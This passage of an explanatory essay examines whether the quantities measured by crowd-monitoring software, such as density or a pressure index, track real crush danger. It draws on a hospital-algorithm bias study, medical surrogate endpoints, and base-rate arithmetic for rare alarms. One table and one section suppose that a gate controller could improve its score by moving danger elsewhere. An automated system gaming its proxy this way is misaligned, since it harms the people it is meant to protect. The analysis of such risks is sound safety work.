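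The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted its label, cost, well. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. The software therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick White patients.

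The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label.

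| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding patients with high costs and patients with many illnesses. They selected very different people, though a developer using the usual accuracy measures might have considered them interchangeable.

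Doctors corrected little of the bias. They decided whether to enrol patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the sickest among them had been chosen. Control-room staff who check density alerts may be similarly limited, because they can dismiss an alert but may never look at a dangerous place that triggered none.

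The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed only the model's label, to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The case still influences policy. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* cites it and calls an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. DHInsights (2026) describes it in a report on the call by the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, for equity audits of AI in health care. The same test would suit a crowd monitor, where two places with the same reading should be equally dangerous.

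Cost was already a poor measure of illness for Black patients before anyone used the score, so this is not a pure example of Goodhart's law. The study also shows how feedback can interfere with an evaluation. If the programme had greatly improved patients' health within the year, the researchers could no longer have used their health to judge whether the scores were right, so they had to run several checks to rule out a large effect. A crowd alarm is harder to evaluate in this respect because the response is supposed to have a large effect within minutes.

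### Which crowd failures have happened

Some of these failures have happened in real crowds, but without an automated controller or without known injuries. Others appear in simulations or follow from the formulas.

| Failure | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Holding people back moves the crowd elsewhere | People built up behind police cordons at the Love Parade while the ramp between them was almost empty | Documented, but police made the decision, not software |
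| Counts fail at unfamiliar densities | Tests on Hajj and drone video | Documented in tests; no known link to an injury |
| Operators raise thresholds to get fewer alerts | French trial of video surveillance | Documented; nobody has shown that it caused harm |
| A controller improves its score by moving the danger | Simulated road traffic and the forecourt calculation | Inferred for crowds |
| The crowd-pressure index falls while force stays high | The formula, and the conditions at Hillsborough | Inferred |
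| Retraining on past alarms confirms the proxy | The way such training works | Inferred |

Software that learns to steer crowds has so far run mainly in simulations, so the lack of a documented accident is weak evidence that it is safe. The Love Parade shows that the mechanism in the forecourt example can operate in a real crowd, but not how often an automated gate would trigger it.

### Warning people and steering them

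A system that only warns people puts less optimisation pressure on its proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form requires an intervention, and a warning alone does not move anyone. A gate controller that adjusts itself every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, all to optimise the same number. An operator who receives five alerts in an evening can look at the video, call a steward and decide to do nothing.

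A warning can also work by giving people a useful fact, with no proxy for danger to optimise. *Preventing congestion in crowd dynamics caused by reversing flow* (2022) simulated people walking down a corridor towards a closed gate. Those who reached it turned back and ran into those still arriving. When a sign or a steward told people further back that the gate was closed, the maximum density fell from about five people per square metre to about three. Everyone in the simulation responded to the information, but real visitors may ignore it.

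The difference shrinks if many people follow the warnings. If thousands of people use an app that shows the least crowded route, it steers them as effectively as a gate, and it may send them all to the place where the cameras undercount most. Staff can also optimise a proxy, for example if their managers judge them by the number of density alerts.

Steering has one clear advantage, speed. A gate can respond within seconds, whereas the crowd manager at the Love Parade waited more than 45 minutes for a police officer. A venue that wants this speed can limit the risk by giving the controller readings from every area where people might have to wait. Following Laidlaw and colleagues, the venue can also restrict the controller to gate settings that staff already use, and return control to staff when densities exceed any in the earlier data.

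Human control is not always safer. A steward closing a gate by hand can see the lane beside it filling up, which a controller without a camera there would not detect. But the officers in the Love Parade cordons stood in front of the waiting crowd, and it still kept growing until the cordons gave way.

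## How to test whether a quantity tracks the danger

Crowd disasters are too rare for a team to choose the target quantity by trial and error, whether the software only warns staff or also moves gates. The team can first check whether the quantity measures the hazard, and then whether lowering the quantity reduces the harm. If so, the team can calculate how many false alarms to expect and fix a threshold before testing the alarm on recordings of dangerous and safe crowds.

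### Does the number measure danger?

Danger in a crowd is what social scientists call a construct, something they cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies social scientists' tests of such inferences to computer systems. Its central idea is *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what its users think it captures.

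They also require reliability, which means that repeated measurements of something unchanged should agree. They cite a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. A crowd monitor's designers can point two cameras at the same crowd, or shift the measuring grid by half a metre. If only one of the cameras or grid positions sets off the alarm, the alarm depends on the method as much as on the crowd. The designers should repeat this check during use because a knock or maintenance work can move a camera so that it no longer covers the intended zone, as the Comité d'évaluation notes.

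A measure has *content validity* if it covers everything that matters about the thing it is meant to measure and nothing else. Designers therefore have to write down which danger they mean. Compression and falls are different hazards, so a measure that suits one could miss the other, and researchers still disagree on whether people suffocate standing up.

The measure should also stay low when only something harmless changes, which is part of *discriminant validity*. The crowd-pressure index fails this check on a busy pavement, where two orderly streams of walkers can raise it to 50 times the Mina threshold.

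*Convergent validity* means that a new measure broadly agrees with established ones. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure creates a false sense of security. Two head-counting models trained on the same labels may agree closely because both miss the people annotators left out.

For crowds, the most useful check is *predictive validity*, which means that a measure predicts related things that were not used to calculate it. The usual test in machine learning is whether a model predicts labels held back from training, so a density estimator passes if it reproduces head counts in new pictures. It has predictive validity only if its readings also rise before people fall, faint or need rescuing over a barrier.

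### Does lowering the number lower the harm?

Medical researchers often cannot wait for the outcome they care about, so they measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Some surrogates have failed badly. After a heart attack, patients with extra heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death, so doctors tried drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial in which 755 patients received one of two such drugs and 743 received a placebo. The trial ended early, after ten months on average, because patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying as those on the placebo. In osteoporosis, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, fluoride increased bone density but also the number of fractures.

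*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse, even though a better surrogate normally goes with a better outcome. This closely resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law.

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making* gives its key condition, which in simplified notation is

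λ(T | S, Z) = λ(T | S)

Here λ is the rate at which the harm T occurs, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment. Once researchers know the surrogate's value, knowing the treatment must not improve their prediction of the harm. The surrogate must also predict the harm, and a treatment that affects the surrogate must also affect the harm.

For a crowd, T could be falls, S local density, and Z whether staff have narrowed a gate. Suppose that when the density is between four and five people per square metre, first-aiders record 10 falls in 5,000 hours with the gate open and 30 in 5,000 hours with it narrowed. The gate makes a difference even though the density is in the same range, so density fails the test. People may be falling at the gate itself, where a density reading for the whole area would not reflect the danger.

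*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's test a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because the surrogate must account for the treatment's entire effect. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the surrogate causes the outcome, since the two may share a cause, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains.

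Many researchers now test surrogates at two levels instead, among individual patients and across trials. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give an example from 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. The surrogate was a complete response, meaning pathologists found no invasive cancer left after drug treatment. Patients with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse or death of other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably prevent more relapses and deaths. Across the trials, a treatment's effect on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death.

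Nearly all the evidence on density shows only that denser crowds have more accidents. Researchers would also have to compare many interventions, such as one-way routes, timed tickets and wider exits, to see whether those that reduced density most also reduced injuries most. Venues could alternate between two interventions that staff already consider safe and count falls or first-aid cases under each. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

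Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict an outcome and still mislead people who act on it, and all three apply to crowds. First, an intervention can affect the harm directly. A barrier may lower the density behind it but give people something to be crushed against. Second, a common cause can produce the correlation. Badly organised events may have both dense crowds and blocked exits, so lowering the density without unblocking the exits would prevent fewer injuries than the correlation suggests. Third, people respond to the reading. If staff open an extra exit whenever density is high, the densest hours may be fairly safe.

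A surrogate that works in one setting can fail in another. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease worsened was once a good surrogate for survival, explaining 98% of the variation in treatment effects between trials. It explained only 46% in a later analysis, when patients had more treatments available after their disease worsened. Similarly, a crowd threshold tested in a stadium with staffed exits may be a poor guide to danger in a city's alleys.

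### How often would the alarm be right?

As in the earlier hypothetical, a detector for a rare danger raises many more false alarms than correct ones. With b as the share of dangerous hours, s as the share of them it detects and f as its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

Suppose one monitored hour in 10,000 leads to a crush, and a detector catches 99% of those hours (s) but also sounds in 1% of safe hours (f). Over a million hours, it would give 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be correct. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could give a false alarm in only about one of every 10,100 safe hours.

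The assumed rate of crushes is also far too high for most cities. If Seoul's 361 Halloween cameras each ran for eight hours a night, one crush per 10,000 camera-hours would mean a crush about every three and a half nights. If only one camera-hour in a million were dangerous, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be correct.

An alarm that is right once in 100 times can still justify a closer look at the video, but seldom an evacuation.

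### How many disasters does a test need?

A detector that catches two disasters out of two has a perfect record, but the record is too short to show much. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching n disasters in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Disasters caught, with none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
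|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Fatal crowd accidents happen about once a month worldwide, so collecting 59 would take about five years, even if a usable camera recorded every one. The drone alarm detected one dangerous episode and missed another, which is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

Testing for false alarms is much easier. If an alarm stays silent for 30,000 safe hours, its false-alarm rate is probably below one per 10,000 hours. A hundred cameras could collect that many hours in less than two weeks, although hours from the same camera resemble each other, so the evidence would be weaker than 30,000 independent hours. The hours also have to come from dense crowds, because silence over an empty square shows little about how often the alarm would go off falsely in a crowd.

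Developers should fix the threshold, the smoothing radius and the required lead time before testing an alarm on a set of recordings. If they adjust the alarm until it fits the recordings, they can waste even a good set. It also helps if the people judging whether an alarm came in time do not know which recordings end in disaster.

### Where the evidence can come from

| Evidence | What it can test | Main bias |
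|---|---|---|
| Video of disasters | Whether an alarm would have sounded, and when | Few cases, often filmed from the wrong place |
| Safe dense crowds | False alarms | Staff may have prevented a crush without recording it |
| Near-miss and first-aid records | Whether readings rise before people get into trouble | People record only what they notice |
| Volunteer experiments | How force, movement and balance are related | Researchers stop well before anyone gets hurt |
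| Simulation | How an alarm reacts to conditions that are known exactly | The model's assumptions determine what counts as danger |

Even lists of disasters are incomplete. Ngai, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing Two Epidemiologic Surveillance Methods to Assess Underestimation of Human Stampedes*, compared two newspaper searches for crowd disasters in India from 2001 to 2010. The first found 34, and the second found six more that met the same criteria, each with one to eight deaths. The first search missed these mainly because it relied on a news database that did not then include local papers.

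The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many disasters both missed. The second search found 24 eligible disasters, including 18 (about 53%) of the 34 found by the first. If it also found 53% of all disasters, there were about 45 in total, and both searches missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because two searches of newspapers are likely to miss the same events. Ngai and colleagues also consider reported injury numbers unreliable, which makes it hard to test an alarm against anything but deaths.

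Most reports of disasters contain little analysis. *Disasters at Mass Gatherings* identified 156 reported incidents of all kinds between 1971 and 2011, but only 21 reports that organisers could learn from.

Safe crowds are the easiest evidence to collect, and the most informative are those that resemble the disasters. For each crush, researchers could select ten safe crowds of similar density in similar places and test whether another quantity distinguishes the crush from them. The Pamplona crowd is a useful negative case because it resembles the disasters, although four years of data from one square are weaker evidence than data from four different venues. Such a comparison can measure detection and false-alarm rates, but it greatly exaggerates how often an alarm would be right, because one crowd in 11 in the sample ends in disaster, far more than in reality. Researchers have to calculate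 that figure using the real rate of crushes.

#### Near misses and first-aid records

Near misses could provide many more positive cases. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) describes near-miss systems as important safety tools in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry. *The right way, and the wrong way, to deal with near misses* (Dalrymple, 2025) compares near misses to the control case in an experiment, because they show what happens when an accident nearly occurs but doesn't.

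To use near misses, crowd managers would need to define them without mentioning density. If staff recorded a near miss whenever density passed six people per square metre, density would predict near misses perfectly by definition, which would not show that it tracks danger. Better criteria would be people losing contact with the ground, falling on top of each other, or asking to be lifted over a barrier because they cannot breathe.

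First-aid records can include people who fainted from heat or alcohol, and they may give the location of the first-aid post instead of where the person got into trouble. People in the densest part of a crowd may be unable to reach the post. A festival could reduce these problems by recording the time and place of every rescue over the front barrier, where staff already see people in difficulty.

Alarms can distort the records too. If a density alarm sends stewards to an area, they will notice more near misses there. A venue can avoid this by first running a new alarm silently, so that staff record incidents without knowing its readings. Staff would still use their existing methods to keep people safe.

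#### Experiments and simulations

Volunteer experiments have to be safe, so they cannot show where harm begins. In an experiment for *Agent-based simulation of collective cooperation*, 13 students stood in an area of 1.55 by 1.70 metres while another student walked through them. The density was 5.3 people per square metre, high enough to trigger many alarms, yet the consent form stated that there were no physical risks. That statement was reasonable, because 14 people cannot build up as much force as several hundred can.

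Simulations can include thousands of people and any amount of force. But Chatagnon and colleagues explain that most models represent people as flat shapes such as circles or ellipses, which cannot realistically lose their balance or fall. In force-based models, small changes to the interaction settings can produce very different results. A simulation can show that an alarm fails under known conditions, such as when cameras miss half the people, but not that it works in a real crush.

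### Is there public data on force or injuries?

Researchers can download video with measured force, but only from small experiments. The archive of the Jülich research centre in Germany holds data from 228 trials in which Feldmann and colleagues pushed rows and groups of up to 36 volunteers. The data include overhead video, head positions, body movements and pressure readings. The pressure sensor was on the punching bag used to push the volunteers, so it measured the initial push but not the force on each person.

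*Temporal segmentation of motion propagation in response to an external impulse* (2024) reanalyses the earlier five-person experiments. Those experiments also measured force at a wall in some trials, but they did not measure force between the people in the middle.

Field measurements are rarer. *A literature review of contacting force measurement methods for pedestrian crowds* describes an experimenter who rode the Beijing metro at rush hour in clothing fitted with pressure sensors. The readings had to be corrected for noise and sensor drift. In another project, pictured in a paper by Chatagnon and colleagues, someone wore a motion-capture suit in the crowd at a punk concert. Combining pressure sensors and motion capture with overhead video would show how well a camera can estimate the force on a body, at least in crowds that are uncomfortable but safe.

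No public dataset appears to pair crowd video with a record of who was injured, where and when. Privacy is an obvious obstacle, and Chang and colleagues note that even data on the types of injury in crowd disasters are limited. After a disaster, investigators sometimes hold both video and injury records, and they could let researchers test an alarm on these without releasing them.

### Several signals in stages

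No single quantity passes every test, so a control room could use several, in the order that danger develops. It would watch inflow and outflow early, then local density, and finally irregular movement and falls. Each stage could lead to a stronger response. *A roadmap for the future of crowd safety research and practice* (Haghani, Coughlan and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that crowd safety as a whole needs several layers of protection, from regulation and planning to emergency response, so that if one layer fails, another can still prevent an accident.

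Responding in stages can also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, the detector sounded correctly in 99 hours and falsely in 9,999. Suppose staff take stronger action only if a second signal, with the same error rates, also sounds. If the two signals err independently, about 98 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, so about half are correct instead of one in 100.

This improvement depends almost entirely on the two signals producing false alarms independently. If half of the false alarms have a cause that always triggers both signals, about 5,050 false alarms remain and fewer than 2% of alarms are correct. Shared causes are likely because the same head-tracking software often supplies density, flow and movement. Rain on the lens or a dancing audience could disturb all three measurements. A ticket count, a pressure sensor on a barrier or an emergency call would be a better second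 signal because it fails for different reasons.

Requiring signals to agree before raising an alarm also delays the response and causes more missed detections. In a sudden rush, the inflow signal may not trigger before people start falling, so a later signal must be able to raise an alarm by itself.

Adding signals also adds thresholds to tune. With three signals and five possible thresholds for each, there are 125 combinations. If each combination had an even chance of catching any given disaster, about 31 would catch both disasters in a test set of two by luck, and a developer could pick one of those and report a perfect record.

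Operators may also struggle when the displays disagree. The inflow display could be green while the density display is red and the movement display is blank because the tracker has lost too many heads. Control room managers can limit the confusion by agreeing beforehand what staff will do at each stage, including when a signal is missing. They should also test the whole system with the people who will use it, because an alarm based on two good signals can still work poorly if staff don't know which one to believe.

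### When a false alarm causes harm

Stopping or redirecting a crowd can create pressure, because people build up behind the barrier or cordon. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* adds that density and noise make people want to leave a crowd. At the Love Parade, people pressed towards a staircase that seemed to offer a way out, which added to the danger.

Suppose, using the earlier figures, that staff stop the crowd at every alarm and that this prevents 80% of the crushes the detector recognises. In a million hours, they would prevent about 79 crushes but also stop 9,999 crowds that were in no danger. If stopping a safe crowd caused a crush more than about once in every 126 stops, the system would cause more crushes than it prevented.

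Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely depends on the place. Holding people in an open park is much less risky than holding them in a tunnel. A test of an alarm should therefore include the response to it. Staff can rehearse that response to see where people would go, and measure the density and waiting times there, including outside the monitored area. After real false alarms, they should record any falls or first-aid cases among the people they held back.

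### What guidance and standards ask for

Crowd guidance deals mainly with planning. The density limits in British and German guidance state how full a space may be, not how often an alarm may fail. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* summarises Keith Still's expert report on the Love Parade, in which he asks organisers to analyse every area where density could rise or people could accumulate. The safety plan must list the risks and name who is responsible for each. Such a plan shows which places a monitoring system should watch, but not whether the quantity it measures tracks the danger there.

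France required an evaluation of its trial of the software. An October 2023 decree made technical performance the evaluation's first subject, but the operators seldom measured what the software missed. A simple check was possible at the Vaires-sur-Marne venue during the Paralympics, where the software detected two police patrols entering a restricted zone. The Comité d'évaluation asked the police, who confirmed that no other patrols had entered that day, so the software had missed none.

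Medicine has more detailed rules that buyers of crowd software could borrow. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, present a checklist for trials that rely on a surrogate. Researchers should state which outcome the surrogate replaces, what evidence supports it, and whether that evidence comes from a similar setting. They should also state whether the trial could detect harm from the treatment and how they plan to check the results against the real outcome. A city could require the same information about a crowd alarm, with falls and breathing difficulty as the outcome and gate closures as the treatment.

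Disclosure alone does not make people validate a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of trials from 2005 and 2006 in which only 37 of 109 reports that used a surrogate as the main outcome discussed its validity. Regulators can push for validation by approving a product provisionally. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete response in breast cancer for accelerated approval of a drug, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before it grants full approval. A city could similarly license a crowd alarm to advise staff at first, and let it control gates only after records of near misses and injuries indicate that its target quantity tracks the danger.
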